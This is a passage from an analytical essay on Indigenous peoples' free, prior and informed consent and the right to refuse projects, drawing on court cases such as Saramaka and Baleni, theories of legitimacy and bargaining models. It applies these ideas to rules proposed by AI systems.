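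Madadeni is their example of a group that is prevented from speaking for itself. The company claimed that it had consulted the community because it had an agreement with the Chief. It had paid her privately, including by buying her daughter a car. The community replied that, under customary law, a Chief speaks for it only after engaging with it on the matter at hand. The company still treated her words as the community's, and the community lost its opportunity to speak. This account relies on the notes of the community's lawyers, including Dina Lupin Townsend herself, so it is one side's version of the dispute.

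A group can also speak and be misunderstood. The philosophers Jennifer Hornsby and Rae Langton gave the example of a woman who says "no" to a man who believes that women play coy. Because he does not recognise her "no" as a refusal, she cannot refuse, even though she uses the right word.

Townsend and Townsend see a parallel in the Kichwa people of Sarayaku, who opposed oil exploration in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Their representatives told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that the forest was alive and that people lived beneath the ground among lakes and mountains. The court wrote about the Kichwa's "worldview" and spiritual identity, but neither accepted nor rejected what they had said about the forest. It did treat an engineer's account of the likely damage as evidence. This example is less clear than the others because the Kichwa won their case and, as Townsend and Townsend acknowledge,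 the speakers may not have meant plain statements of fact. But an official, or an AI system that sorts public comments, could make the same mistake by filing a warning about groundwater under "cultural values".

Colombia's position on consent is the case that bears most directly on refusal. The American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2016) requires states to obtain FPIC before they adopt measures or approve projects that may affect these peoples. Colombia added footnotes declaring that this gives communities no power of veto. After a disagreement there must instead be "formulas for consensus-building or agreement with the community". The argument that this silences a community runs as follows:

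1. Giving and withholding consent are both things that people do in speaking.
2. Each has a standard purpose. People give consent to let someone go ahead, and withhold it to make them stop.
3. Colombia recognises that a community has withheld consent, so the community has been heard correctly.
4. But under the footnotes a refusal can never, as a matter of law, stop the project. It only leads to more talks.
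5. The community's refusal is therefore systematically without consequence, almost as if it had not spoken.

People can fail to get their way without being silenced. The boy who cried wolf, for example, had simply lost his credibility. Townsend and Townsend use "silencing" only for obstruction that is both systematic and unjust, so their conclusion depends on whether the community was entitled to stop the project. Colombia would deny that it was, and courts disagree.

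There is also a case for going further than they do. They describe a refusal as an attempt to *convince* the other party to stop, and the UN Expert Mechanism uses the same word. But a homeowner who turns down an offer for her house doesn't need to convince the buyer of anything, because he has no right to the house until she agrees. If consent is a power of this kind, Colombia's footnotes not only frustrate a refusal but remove the community's power to refuse, leaving it only a power to object.

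Talks can continue after a "no". A doctor may try to change a patient's mind, and a company may come back with a smaller mine. Consent is still operative as long as the project stays stopped during the talks, and afterwards if they fail.

### Almost no government passes the test

The most serious objection to requiring operative consent for AI-proposed rules is that ordinary government does without it. The premises are these:

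1. A legitimate state, in Simmons's sense, has an exclusive moral right to impose binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to use force against those who do not.
2. A state can get this right over people only through their actual consent, which must be free and informed.
3. Living in a country, feeling loyal to it, or being someone who would have agreed if asked does not amount to actual consent.
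4. Very few people have actually consented, so no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects.
5. Most of us nevertheless think that a decent state may pass laws and enforce them.
6. An AI system's part in proposing a rule is no reason to hold the rule to a higher standard.
7. Requiring consent for AI-proposed rules therefore demands too much of them.

Simmons supplies the first four premises but not the conclusion. In *Consent Theory for Libertarians* (2005) he defends actual consent as the right standard for states, however few meet it. The sixth premise depends on what is distinctive about AI-proposed rules, which is a separate argument. The other premises are open to several replies.

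Simmons would reply that the fifth premise treats two questions as one. A state is *justified* if it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. It is *legitimate* with respect to a person only if its dealings with that person have given it a right to rule them. A benevolent dictatorship could be justified without being legitimate. Simmons also thinks that even a thoroughly evil government may be justified in punishing rape, because anyone would be justified in preventing it. On this view, existing states lack something worth having because people have not consented to them, but they may still deserve support. Their lack of consent is therefore no reason to drop the standard. An AI-proposed rule against poisoning a river could likewise be worth enforcing even if nobody had consented to it.

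Another reply is that operative consent requires less than Simmons does. He requires the consent of each person, whereas FPIC is the decision of a people through its own institutions. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* similarly holds that those who unite into a community give its majority the power to act for them, unless they have expressly agreed on a larger number. This makes the requirement feasible, but if 40 percent vote against a rule, they have not consented to it as individuals, and Simmons would say that any right to bind them needs some other basis.

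It is also much easier to ask people about a new rule than about a state that existed before they were born. Hume thought that nearly all governments began in conquest or usurpation, but he still called popular consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists. He also observed that rulers often consult people's inclinations under a settled constitution, but hardly ever during a revolution. A proposed rule for allocating irrigation water can wait for a vote. This reply is limited because, as Hume noted, human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, so the rule will soon bind people who were too young to vote on it.

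Other philosophers reject the second premise and look for a source of obligation outside consent. Under H.L.A. Hart's principle of fair play, people who benefit from a joint enterprise owe the other participants their share of the effort. Robert Nozick objected that you would then owe your neighbours a day of broadcasting on their public entertainment system because you had benefited from overhearing it. Defenders of fair play answer that the principle covers only benefits that are worth the effort and fairly shared. David Estlund argues that people's refusal of an authority is void if refusing is wrong because the authority performs morally necessary tasks. Either theory might support a rule that nobody agreed to. But someone has to judge whether the benefits are worth the effort or the task is necessary, and if the proponent makes that judgment, it can use these theories to get around a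 refusal.

Other views base legitimacy on contestation, meaning people's ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. Philip Pettit is the best-known philosopher to take this approach. Hanna Pitkin holds a related but different view. As Singh summarises it, she argues that a government's moral quality makes it legitimate, and stresses the duty to resist tyranny.

Contestation has advantages for rules because a population cannot vote on every adjustment to a bus timetable but can complain about a bad one and get it reversed. It is much less suitable for a dam, since a successful appeal does not restore a flooded valley. It also burdens objectors, who need time, money and knowledge of how the rule works. Contestation may serve most of the purposes of consent where a harm is reversible and a challenge can really undo the rule, but only refusal beforehand protects people from permanent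 harm.

### Consent between software agents

Computer scientists have a practical reason to define consent exactly. An AI agent that books a trip or shares a photograph acts on other people's property and data, so it needs to be able to check whether it has permission. Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent. The person giving consent must communicate it, act without coercion, hold true and complete beliefs, be mentally fit, intend to consent, pay attention, and meet legal conditions such as a minimum age. The party receiving consent must not dominate or mislead the person giving it.

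Apeiron and colleagues represent consent formally as ⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩, where *G* gives consent, *R* receives it, *N* is the set of norms they have agreed, *g* is the receiver's stated goal and *t* is the action. Their example is an early Facebook feature that suggested who was in a photograph and allegedly stored biometric data without users' consent. In the model, a user authorises Facebook to scan a photo in order to suggest a tag. The prohibition on storing biometric data stays in force because nothing in *N* lifts it.

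In the model, each consent begins as a negotiation and becomes active if both sides agree on the norms. An active consent can end with the norms honoured or violated, expire unused, or return to negotiation when someone withdraws. If the two sides never agree, the action remains prohibited. A "no" therefore blocks the action, which it does not do under Colombia's footnotes. But nobody has yet built the model into a working multi-agent system or tried it with users. It also assumes that each resource has a single owner, so it does not yet cover land that a people holds in common. Apeiron and colleagues leave group ownership to future work.

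Related models have the same limit. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) represents permission for robots as a record of one consenting human, the permitted actions, where and when they are allowed, the exclusions, and whether the permission can be passed on, which by default it cannot. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) proposes recording which terms of service one AI agent accepted from another, and whether it kept to them, when both are working on a person's task. Neither design provides for consent by a village assembly. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) states that agents acting for several parties need protocols for group consent, and that it remains unclear whose consent should govern effects on bystanders.

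*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) goes beyond individuals. Its basic principle is unanimity weighted by what each person has at stake. The threshold for approval, θ, is 1 when everyone must agree, and an institution can choose a lower value as a compromise. Suppose a mine would take the pasture of ten herders, each with a stake of 10, and bring some trade to 100 townspeople, each with a stake of 1. If θ is 0.6 and every townsperson says yes while every herder says no, the yes side has 100 of the 200 points and the mine does not go ahead. But the model applies only once someone has identified the people affected and put their stakes on a common scale. If the mine's proponent did this and gave each herder a stake of 1, the yes side would win with 100 of 110 points.

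## Consultation or veto in law

Because UNDRIP leaves open what follows a refusal, governments, courts and UN bodies read FPIC in different ways.

Under the strictest reading, FPIC gives the affected people the right to veto a project. Under the most permissive reading, it is a duty to seek their agreement in good faith, and the state may still approve the project if the talks fail. Others favour a sliding scale, where the state must always consult and consent becomes mandatory as the impact on the people grows.

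The drafting history supports the permissive reading, at least for mines and similar projects. *The South Africa High Court Baleni judgment* (Mensi, 2022) points out that an earlier draft of UNDRIP required states to "obtain" consent, while the final text has the softer "in order to obtain". The drafters kept firm wording for relocation and hazardous waste, so they could make consent a condition when they wanted to. But the softer phrase does not authorise a state to proceed after a refusal.

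Several governments follow the permissive reading. According to Amnesty International's *Indigenous Peoples, FPIC, Business & Human Rights* (2025), the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination regretted in 2020 that Canada treated FPIC as a duty to hold a meaningful dialogue rather than to achieve a specific result. The United States offers less, because the federally recognised tribes its agencies consult have no right to withhold consent, and many traditional governments are excluded from the arrangement.

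The same UN committee has leaned towards the strict reading. In 2003 it told Ecuador that merely consulting communities before extracting minerals or oil from under their land was not enough. Mensi notes, however, that at other times the committee asked only for meaningful consultation.

### Saramaka: consent for the largest projects

The Saramaka (also spelled Saamaka) descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the forests of Suriname. Between 1997 and 2004 the government issued at least four logging concessions and a number of mining concessions on their territory. Surinamese law gave them no title to the land, only a privilege to use it, and Suriname had not ratified ILO Convention 169.

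Suriname argued before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that all natural resources belonged to the state. A Saramaka captain testified that his people owned everything "from the very top of the trees to the very deepest place" underground. The court accepted neither claim in full in its 2007 judgment. It held that the right to property in the American Convention on Human Rights protects communal land and the resources that a people has traditionally used and needs for its survival. The state may restrict this right by law if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and serves a legitimate aim, but not if it would deny the Saramaka their survival as a people.

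The court therefore set conditions for any concession on Saramaka land:

- The state must consult the Saramaka early, in good faith and according to their customs, with the aim of reaching agreement.
- The Saramaka must receive a reasonable share of the benefits.
- Independent experts must first assess the environmental and social impact.
- For a large-scale project with a major impact on the territory, the state must also obtain the people's free, prior and informed consent.

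Suriname had conceded that the level of consultation required depends on the rights at stake. The court agreed, and held that the highest level requires the state to obtain consent.

The judgment does not define a "major" impact in hectares, trees or households. In a 2008 interpretation, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required consent when a large project could affect the integrity of the people's lands and resources, which seems a lower threshold. The weakness of any sliding scale is that whoever classifies the project also decides whether the people can refuse it.

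Suriname has carried out only parts of the judgment. It paid US$675,000 into a development fund, which helped pay for drinking water and a clinic, but by 2017 it had not recognised the Saramaka as a legal person, according to Both ENDS's *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting*. The government later commissioned an official map of the territory. Officials said that only parliament could give the map legal force and that there were not enough votes, according to Mongabay's *As logging booms in Suriname, forest communities race to win land rights* (2024). The concessions continued, and by June 2024 they covered 32 percent of Saamaka territory, according to the International Land Coalition, which campaigns for land rights.

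A refusal may have had some effect since then. In April 2024 the government approved a gold concession, nearly half of which lay inside Saamaka territory. In December 2025 more than 125 community members issued a declaration rejecting the concession, then marched to deliver the declaration to the president and the national assembly. A petition by the Saamaka People (2026) reports that the project is on hold and that people who spoke out have received threats. This is the campaigners' account, and the project could still resume.

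In August 2026 President Jennifer Simons stopped new mining concessions and renewals but let existing mines continue, according to Starnieuws' *President Simons bevriest mijnbouwconcessies en wil volledig overzicht concessiehouders* (2026). A new act also protects a five-kilometre zone around villages. Seven organisations objected that people hunt, fish and farm much further away, and that the government could use a temporary law to delay recognising their land rights, as Times of Suriname's *Stichting Mulokt warns government* reported. Parliament has had a bill on collective rights since 2021, but the Saramaka still have no legal title nineteen years after the judgment.

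### Sarayaku: a refusal that the court did not need to enforce

In 1996 Ecuador signed an oil contract that covered much of the territory of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku. The state did not consult them. In 2000 their assembly turned down the company's offer of money and jobs, but crews entered in 2002 and 2003 to survey for oil and left about 1.4 tonnes of explosives in the ground.

In *Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the Inter-American Court held that Ecuador had violated the Sarayaku people's rights to consultation, communal property and cultural identity. It ordered the state to remove explosives from the community's land, pay compensation and consult the community before any future extraction there.

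The court did not apply the consent requirement from *Saramaka*. It could decide the case on the lack of consultation alone, and the oil contract had already ended in 2010, so it never ruled on whether the assembly's refusal should have stopped the survey. Sarayaku did keep the oil company from drilling, and the government apologised in the village in 2014, but most of the explosives were still underground years later.

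### Haida: before a people has proved its title

Canada's leading case concerns people who claim land but have not yet proved in court that it is theirs. The Haida have long claimed title to Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off British Columbia. The province licensed a company to log there in 1961, renewed the licence several times, and then approved its transfer to another company, Weyerhaeuser, over Haida objections. The province argued that it owed the Haida nothing until they proved their claim. Proving it could take many years, and the old cedar forests might be gone by then.

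In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected that argument. Governments must consult as soon as they know of a credible claim, and must sometimes change their plans to accommodate it. The duty grows with the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the harm, from giving notice to deep consultation. But according to the Canada Climate Law Initiative's summary of the ruling, consultation gives Indigenous peoples no veto over development in their territories. Canada also has a sliding scale, but it does not require consent for unproven claims.

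In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that once Aboriginal title is recognised, nobody may use the land without the community's consent unless the government can justify overriding it. According to the UN Expert Mechanism, the government must show that it has consulted the community, that its aim is compelling for the community as well as the wider public, and that the action is necessary and proportionate. The action must also not deprive future generations of a substantial part of the land's benefits.

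The Haida gained more through politics than the 2004 judgment alone would have given them. After more protests and years of negotiation, British Columbia recognised their title to all of Haida Gwaii in 2024. The Haida achieved this with a right to consultation but no veto, though they also had a strong claim, a blockade and the prospect of more litigation.

### Baleni: consent from an ordinary statute

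The Umgungundlovu community lives on South Africa's east coast, where the Australian company Transworld Energy and Mineral Resources (TEM) applied to mine titanium on 2,859 hectares. The mine would have displaced residents and disturbed family graves. By custom, the community needs more than a simple majority to approve an outsider's application for its land.

Two statutes seemed to conflict. The mining act makes the state custodian of all minerals and requires mining companies to consult. A 1996 act protects people who hold customary land rights without a title deed, and forbids anyone to deprive them of those rights without their consent. The mining company, TEM, and the government argued that the mining act governed, so consultation was enough. In 2018 the High Court held in *Baleni* that both acts applied, and that TEM had to obtain the community's full and informed consent.

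Mensi calls this one of the few cases in which a domestic court has found a right to consent, not only to consultation, under both domestic and international law. He is less convinced by the court's use of international law. One of the UN documents the court cited says only that states "should" obtain consent, and another, the Human Rights Committee's decision in *Poma Poma v. Peru*, calls for effective participation. The South African statute is a firmer basis for the right, which suggests that a people may gain more from a clear provision in a land act than from UN documents.

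The High Court did not say what happens if a community refuses. Presumably the minister cannot then grant the mining right, but the 1996 act preserves the state's power to expropriate land. In 2016, long before the ruling, gunmen killed Sikhosiphiso Rhadebe, who chaired the local committee against the mine. No mine had opened by 2025.

### The UN experts

The UN Human Rights Council appoints a Special Rapporteur, an independent expert on the rights of Indigenous peoples. In 2003, the first Rapporteur, Rodolfo Stavenhagen, called FPIC "essential" for major development projects. He argued that the authorities promoting such projects often do not understand, let alone foresee, the social changes that follow.

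His successor, James Anaya, wrote in 2009 that UNDRIP does not give Indigenous peoples a general veto power, and that consent is the objective of consultation. But he added that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against going ahead without consent. By 2013 he had adopted a firmer rule that mining and drilling within Indigenous territories generally require consent.

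The UN Expert Mechanism's 2018 study adopts the sliding scale and requires consent wherever a significant, direct impact is likely. It cites Anaya's 2009 report for this requirement, though the report sets out only a presumption. It also cites Colombia's Constitutional Court, which requires consent for displacement, the storage of toxic waste and projects that put a group's existence at risk.

According to the study, a state that proceeds after a refusal "moves into a legal grey area" and risks lawsuits. This seems to be a grey area rather than a clear breach because the UN Expert Mechanism allows exceptional overrides. The state must prove that an override is necessary and proportionate for achieving the human rights objectives of society as a whole, and Anaya holds that commercial gain or public revenue alone is not a valid reason.

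### The argument against a veto

Governments that reject a veto usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Minerals and other natural resources belong to the state, which holds them for the whole population.
2. The state must be able to develop them when the national interest requires it.
3. A veto would let one community, perhaps of a few hundred people, block a project that benefits millions.
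4. The final decision must therefore stay with the state, and FPIC can only be a duty to seek agreement.

The first premise has strong support in law. The International Court of Justice treats a state's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources as customary international law, and Mensi concludes that a veto would conflict with it. But owning the minerals does not settle who controls the land and water around them, and a company cannot reach the ore without disturbing the land above it. The Inter-American Court noted in *Saramaka* that logging removes the animals people hunt and that mining can spoil the water they fish in. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights also holds that states may not dispose of minerals under Indigenous land at their discretion.

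A farmer whose land is taken for a road or railway can use compensation to buy another farm, but the Saramaka cannot buy another territory in which to live as Saramaka. This difference answers a possible objection from defenders of the state, that Indigenous peoples would be privileged over ordinary landowners, whose land governments expropriate. Suriname made a similar complaint about discrimination.

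The national interest is a stronger argument against an absolute veto. A region might need a power line that has only one feasible route. The UN Expert Mechanism and the Supreme Court of Canada both leave room for an override in such a case, but they resist letting the government decide by itself that its own project is important enough. Much of the dispute is about who judges whether an override is justified, and whether they do so before work begins.

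The objection that one group could block many is stronger for some projects than for others. A people that refuses a mine on its own land stops only that mine, and that people would bear most of the damage from it. But if a pipeline crosses ten territories, a single refusal could defeat a project that the other nine peoples want. The sliding scale helps because it requires consent only for serious impacts, but it does not solve the problem if the pipeline would seriously harm the people who refuse. A right to refuse also gives its holder more bargaining power, which makes deadlock less common than the objection implies, though perhaps not rare.

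### The argument for a right to refuse

The case on the other side runs as follows:

1. Indigenous peoples have a right to self-determination, which includes control over their lands.
2. They held those lands before the present state existed, and many never validly gave them up.
3. Consultation that cannot end in a refusal changes little.
4. Their rights over land must therefore include a power to refuse what others want to do with it.

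Critics accept self-determination but read it narrowly, as autonomy within an existing state. Mensi argues that international law gives a right to consent before natural resources are exploited only to certain peoples without independence, such as those of territories that do not yet govern themselves. However, the Inter-American Court noted that a UN committee applies the self-determination article of the human rights covenants to Indigenous peoples, who may under that article "freely dispose of their natural wealth and resources". The critics have a point about what states have agreed to so far, but it is less clear why autonomy should exclude deciding whether to mine the land where a people exercises it.

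Prior title can be difficult to prove, especially for peoples whose records are oral and whose land several groups have used. *Haida* partly addresses this problem because it gives governments duties even while a claim is unproven. Prior title also cannot be the whole basis of the right. The Saramaka arrived in Suriname after European colonists, but the Inter-American Court protected their territory because they had long occupied it and depended on it.

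Some figures from Colombia support the claim that consultation changes little. The UN Expert Mechanism cites about 156 consultations there between 1991 and 2012. Indigenous peoples opposed the proposal in three out of ten cases, yet 95 percent of projects reached "favourable outcomes". If the two figures cover the same projects, most of the opposed ones went ahead in some form. But the figures come from different submissions, and some projects with favourable outcomes might have changed a great deal to gain support.

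Procedures in other countries allow even less influence. Amnesty International reports that the Swedish state licensed a nickel mine on Sámi land at Rönnbäck before anyone had assessed its environmental and social impact, and left the consultation to the mining company. In Nevada, the government repeatedly denied requests from tribes and their supporters for more time to study plans for lithium mines. None of the project documents Amnesty reviewed named FPIC as the aim.

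Still, the general claim that consultation changes little is too strong. It can move a road away from a burial ground or expose a bad impact assessment, and a duty to consult gives a community grounds to sue. But consultation cannot protect a people that objects to the mine itself rather than its design. So for projects that could end a people's way of life, the case seems stronger for a power to refuse than against it, if the power has a narrow exception and someone other than the proponent decides when that exception applies. For a footbridge or a small change to a permit, good-faith consultation is probably enough.

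### Why some Indigenous leaders reject the word

Some defenders of FPIC do not want to call it a veto. One Indigenous leader told Canadian parliamentarians in June 2024 that it means "shared decision-making with all levels of government" and is not a veto (openparliament.ca, 2024). In this view, FPIC opens a discussion with governments and industry about investment, and investment goes badly unless the parties talk early and often.

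The UN Expert Mechanism considers that arguments about a veto "largely detract from and undermine the legitimacy" of FPIC. These arguments focus on the moment of refusal, whereas its study describes a long negotiation in which a people can also propose an alternative.

The word "veto" also makes a refusal sound like interference in someone else's decision, as when a president vetoes a bill that a legislature was entitled to pass. A people that refuses a mine in its own valley is more like a homeowner who turns down an offer for her house.

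This matters, but it doesn't settle who has the final say. Shared decision-making can mean that neither side may act alone, which in effect gives each a veto. It can also mean that both sides talk and the government decides. A community that accepts the phrase without asking which meaning applies could end up without the veto it thought it had.

### Canada's attempt to shorten the process

Canada passed a law in 2021 that commits it to bring its legislation into line with UNDRIP. Courts are still working out what such commitments require, including in *Gitxaała v. British Columbia*. The Building Canada Act, in force since 26 June 2025, works against that commitment. Prime Minister Mark Carney's government presented it as a response to Donald Trump's tariffs and other threats. Policy Options reported that Carney called the old process "arduous" because projects went through steps such as environmental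 assessment and consultation with First Nations one after another.

The act lets the cabinet designate a port, pipeline, dam or other project as being in the national interest. Once it does, section 6 treats the remaining federal findings as already made in the project's favour. A single "conditions document" then serves as the permit under all the relevant laws, and section 22 allows the cabinet to exempt projects from some laws.

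The act requires consultation, as ministers point out, but it does not make designation depend on a community's agreement. The Government of Canada's *First Nations Major Projects Summit* describes meaningful consultation with First Nations at three stages. Consultation before designation could improve on the old process, since a community would hear of a project before companies had spent years planning it. But by the time officials consult on the conditions, the cabinet has already decided that the project should go ahead, so the community can influence only how it is carried out.

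Nine First Nations in Ontario have asked a court to strike down parts of the act, along with a provincial law on special economic zones. They argue that the laws violate their right to self-determination and the government's duty of reconciliation, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Canada's First Nations challenge fast-track laws*. Their lawyer, Kate Kempton, told The Hill Times that a government that meant to preserve its duties to First Nations would not have given itself the power to waive so many rules.

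According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Loi visant à bâtir le Canada*, the government has since created an Indigenous Advisory Council and committed to doubling a loan guarantee programme to $10 billion so that communities can buy shares in major projects. Part-ownership could be worth a great deal to a community that wants a project, but it does nothing for a community that doesn't want it.

### Writing down what follows a refusal

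One more sentence in UNDRIP could have settled whether a government may proceed when consultation ends without consent, a question that has been litigated for two decades. Rules on AI-proposed measures could easily repeat the omission. Suppose a law requires a ministry to consult farmers "in order to obtain their consent" before it adopts an AI system's plan for sharing irrigation water. The ministry holds ten meetings and answers every question, and 70 percent of the farmers vote against the plan. The ministry could adopt it the next day and argue that it had complied, because it had consulted the farmers in the hope of obtaining their consent.

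The law could instead keep the existing water shares in force after a refusal. If it allows an override, it should specify who may order one, on what grounds, and who has to prove those grounds. A law that requires consent only for serious changes also has to specify who decides which changes are serious. If the ministry or its AI system decides, it could classify the plan as minor and never have to ask the farmers.

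## How the right to refuse changes the bargain

The consequences of a refusal also matter to communities that say yes, because both sides negotiate knowing what will follow if the talks fail. Two small economic models show why this outcome, called the default, often matters more than how well the parties negotiate. The figures in both models are illustrative.

### A mine and a village

The first model uses a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for a bargain between two parties. Each party receives what it would get under the default, plus a share of the gain from the agreement. If the parties can pay each other in money that both value equally, each gets half of the gain.

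Suppose a mine would earn a company *V* = 100 and cost the nearby community *H* = 30 in lost pasture and dirty water. If they agree, the company pays the community *T*. The company then has *V* − *T* and the community has *T* − *H*, which add up to 70 whatever the payment. Let *a* be what the company gets under the default and *b* what the community gets. The gain from agreeing is *G* = *V* − *H* − *a* − *b*, and an equal split means that

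*T* = *H* + *b* + *G*/2.

If a refusal stops the mine, both sides get nothing under the default, so *a* and *b* are 0. The gain is 70, and the company pays 30 + 0 + 35 = 65. Each side ends up 35 better off than without the mine.

If the mine goes ahead even when the community refuses, the company gets 100 and the community gets −30 without an agreement. An agreement adds nothing, so the company pays nothing. In an intermediate case, where a refusal only delays the mine and costs the company 10, *a* is 90, *b* is −30, the gain from agreeing is 10, and the company pays 5.

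| What a refusal does | Default (company, community) | Gain from agreeing | Payment with an equal split | Payment if the community gets none or all of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the mine | 0, 0 | 70 | 65 | 30 to 100 |
| Delays the mine | 90, −30 | 10 | 5 | 0 to 10 |
| Changes nothing | 100, −30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A community with a veto receives 30, enough to cover its costs, even if it negotiates terribly. That is more than the 10 that a community able only to delay the mine could get by negotiating perfectly. Better lawyers and longer talks can change the payment only within a range set by what happens if the two sides don't agree.

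If the mine would instead cost the community 120, it would do more harm than good. A community with a veto would need at least 120 to agree, but the company could pay at most 100 without losing money, so the mine would not be built. If the company only had to consult the community, it could go ahead and earn 100 while the community lost 120. In theory the community could pay the company to leave, and splitting the gain equally would put the price at 110. But few villages could raise that much, and they would be paying to keep using their own valley.

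Good talks are still worthwhile because they can improve the project itself. In the earlier example of the mine that costs the community 30, moving the waste dump might cost the company 5 and cut the community's harm to 10. If the community has a veto, the company has a reason to move the dump, since it would then pay the community 52.5 instead of 65 and keep 42.5 instead of 35. If the mine goes ahead regardless, a company that cares only about profit would move the dump only if the community paid it at least 5.

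The model also shows why consent is not operative if refusing brings a penalty. Take the mine that costs the community 120. Suppose the community's veto is legally secure, but the government will withdraw services worth 30 from any village that uses it. The default is now 0 for the company and −30 for the community. With an equal split, the company pays 95 and keeps 5, while the community ends up 25 worse off than before anyone proposed the mine. Signing is still rational, because refusing would leave the community 30 worse off. A mine that destroys more value than it earns would therefore go ahead with a signed agreement.

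The model is highly simplified. It measures a burial ground on the same scale as a royalty, though some communities would refuse any sum, and it assumes that each side knows the other's figures. *The Costs of Decision-Making* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) points out that each party to a bargain can gain by hiding how much it wants a deal. With a veto, for example, a community that claimed its cost was 50 when it was really 30 would receive 75 instead of 65.

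### The power of the drafter

In the first model, the two sides negotiate the terms, but with many rules, people can only vote yes or no on a finished text. If the company could make a single final offer, the village would do much worse, even with a veto. The company would offer just over 30 and keep almost the whole gain of 70.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this kind of vote. American officials propose spending, such as school budgets, and local residents vote on it in a referendum. The drafter, whom they call the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible. Voters approve the proposal if it is at least as good for them as the default.

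Suppose an irrigation authority drafts a rule on what percentage of the farmers' water it may divert to a town. The default percentage is *q* = 0. The median farmer, who is in the middle when the farmers line up by the percentage they prefer, wants *m* = 4, and the drafter wants *d* = 10. Everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal.

In a vote between 0 and some proposal *x*, the median farmer, who wants 4 percent, prefers any *x* between 0 and 8 because it is closer to 4 than 0 is. Farmers who want to give the town more than 4 percent will also vote for it. A proposal of 7.9 therefore passes, and the authority gets almost twice what the median farmer wants. The median farmer is barely better off than with no rule, so nearly all the benefit of agreeing goes to the drafter.

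If the farmers can amend the text, someone will propose 4, and it will pass because a majority prefers 4 to 7.9 and to any other figure. The farmers can reject the final rule whether or not they can amend it, but amending it roughly halves the amount of water they give up.

The worse the default, the more the drafter can get. When *q* is below *m*, the highest figure that can pass is just under 2*m* − *q*, though the drafter will not propose more than their own ideal. If the default were 2 instead of 0, the limit would fall from 8 to 6. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one they will approve, though the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one even if all of them would prefer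 a cheaper one.

This led Romer and Rosenthal to doubt laws under which public programmes lapse unless legislators renew them. If legislators can't accept having no programme, such laws give more power to the government agency that writes the renewal, although supporters expected them to restrain agencies. An expiry date on an AI system's water rule could have the same effect. If rejecting the renewal would leave the farmers with no rule for sharing water, they might accept a bad one, so defaulting to last year's shares would protect them better.

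Oregon offered a way to test the model because each school district had a limit on what it could spend without asking voters. The limit depended on a base from 1916, increased by 6 percent a year, so the consequences of a "no" vote varied widely between districts. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low base would spend more, other things being equal, but they were still developing the test when they published.

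Romer and Rosenthal's first model has only one vote. In practice, voters might reject an offer of 7.9 and wait for a better one if the drafter has to make it. Their *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) extends the analysis to uncertain turnout and to drafters who exploit a series of elections.

### What the drafter knows

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the drafter knows exactly what voters want. Suppose instead that the irrigation authority knows only that the median farmer is equally likely to want 3, 4 or 5 percent. The most it could get through a vote would then be about 6, 8 or 10 percent, respectively.

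A proposal of 6 always passes, one of 8 passes two times in three, and one of 10 passes one time in three. If the authority values every percentage point equally, the three proposals are worth 6, 5.3 and 3.3 to it on average, so it proposes 6. If the median farmer wants 4, the result is only 2 points too high. The farmers are protected because the authority doesn't know what the median farmer wants. If it did, it would propose 8, and the median farmer would gain nothing from the rule.

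An AI system could predict what residents would accept. The Habermas Machine already predicts how each member of a group would rank different statements, and uses those rankings to find one the group will like. A ministry could instead use them to find the text closest to its own wishes that 51 percent would still accept, testing thousands of versions before anyone votes. Residents who had told an AI interviewer the most they would put up with would have given away their bargaining position.

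It would help the ministry to know everyone's preferences, not just the median voter's. Romer and Rosenthal work through the bridge example with three voters, and the voter the department has to satisfy changes several times as the old bridge gets better. A drafter who always aimed at the median voter would often ask for too much or too little.

This is an inference from the model, not a finding about any system in use. It also depends on what the drafter wants. An authority that shared the farmers' aims would use the interviews to propose 4 on its first attempt. The danger arises when the drafter knows what people will accept, wants something else and faces no competing draft.

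In the model, amendments solve the problem however much the drafter knows, but they are less reliable for a long regulation. The result of 4 depends on there being a single number to decide, whereas a real rule covers many points. Majorities can then prefer a second version to the first, a third to the second and the first to the third, so whoever decides the order of the votes may regain much of the drafter's power. Farmers also can't make much use of the right to propose amendments without the time and expertise to write them.

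### Evidence from mining agreements

Australia's system for mining on native title land comes close to the weakest default in the first model. Native title is the legal recognition of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples' rights in land under their own laws and customs. If a company wants to mine there, the native title holders generally have the right to negotiate. After at least six months of good-faith talks, any party can ask an arbitral body, usually the National Native Title Tribunal, to decide whether the project may go ahead.

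The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), which advises the government on changing the law, reviewed this system in *Fulfilling the Promise of Mabo* (2026). The ALRC reported that the tribunal had ruled on 200 contested proposals by June 2024 and refused six, or 3 percent. If the community's refusal has only a 3 percent chance of stopping the mine in the first model, the company's payment falls from 65 to about 2.

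The ALRC found that this puts native title holders under substantial pressure to accept the company's offer, because they expect to do worse in arbitration. The tribunal cannot order a company to share its profits, and the law seems to rule out other financial conditions too. Native title holders can seek compensation separately, but by March 2026 the statutory scheme had produced no awards for any project or grant since the act began 32 years earlier.

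The 200 proposals exclude every dispute that the parties settled, so they are not a random sample. Some communities with strong cases may have won good terms without a ruling. Still, a community deciding whether to sign has to take those 194 approvals into account.

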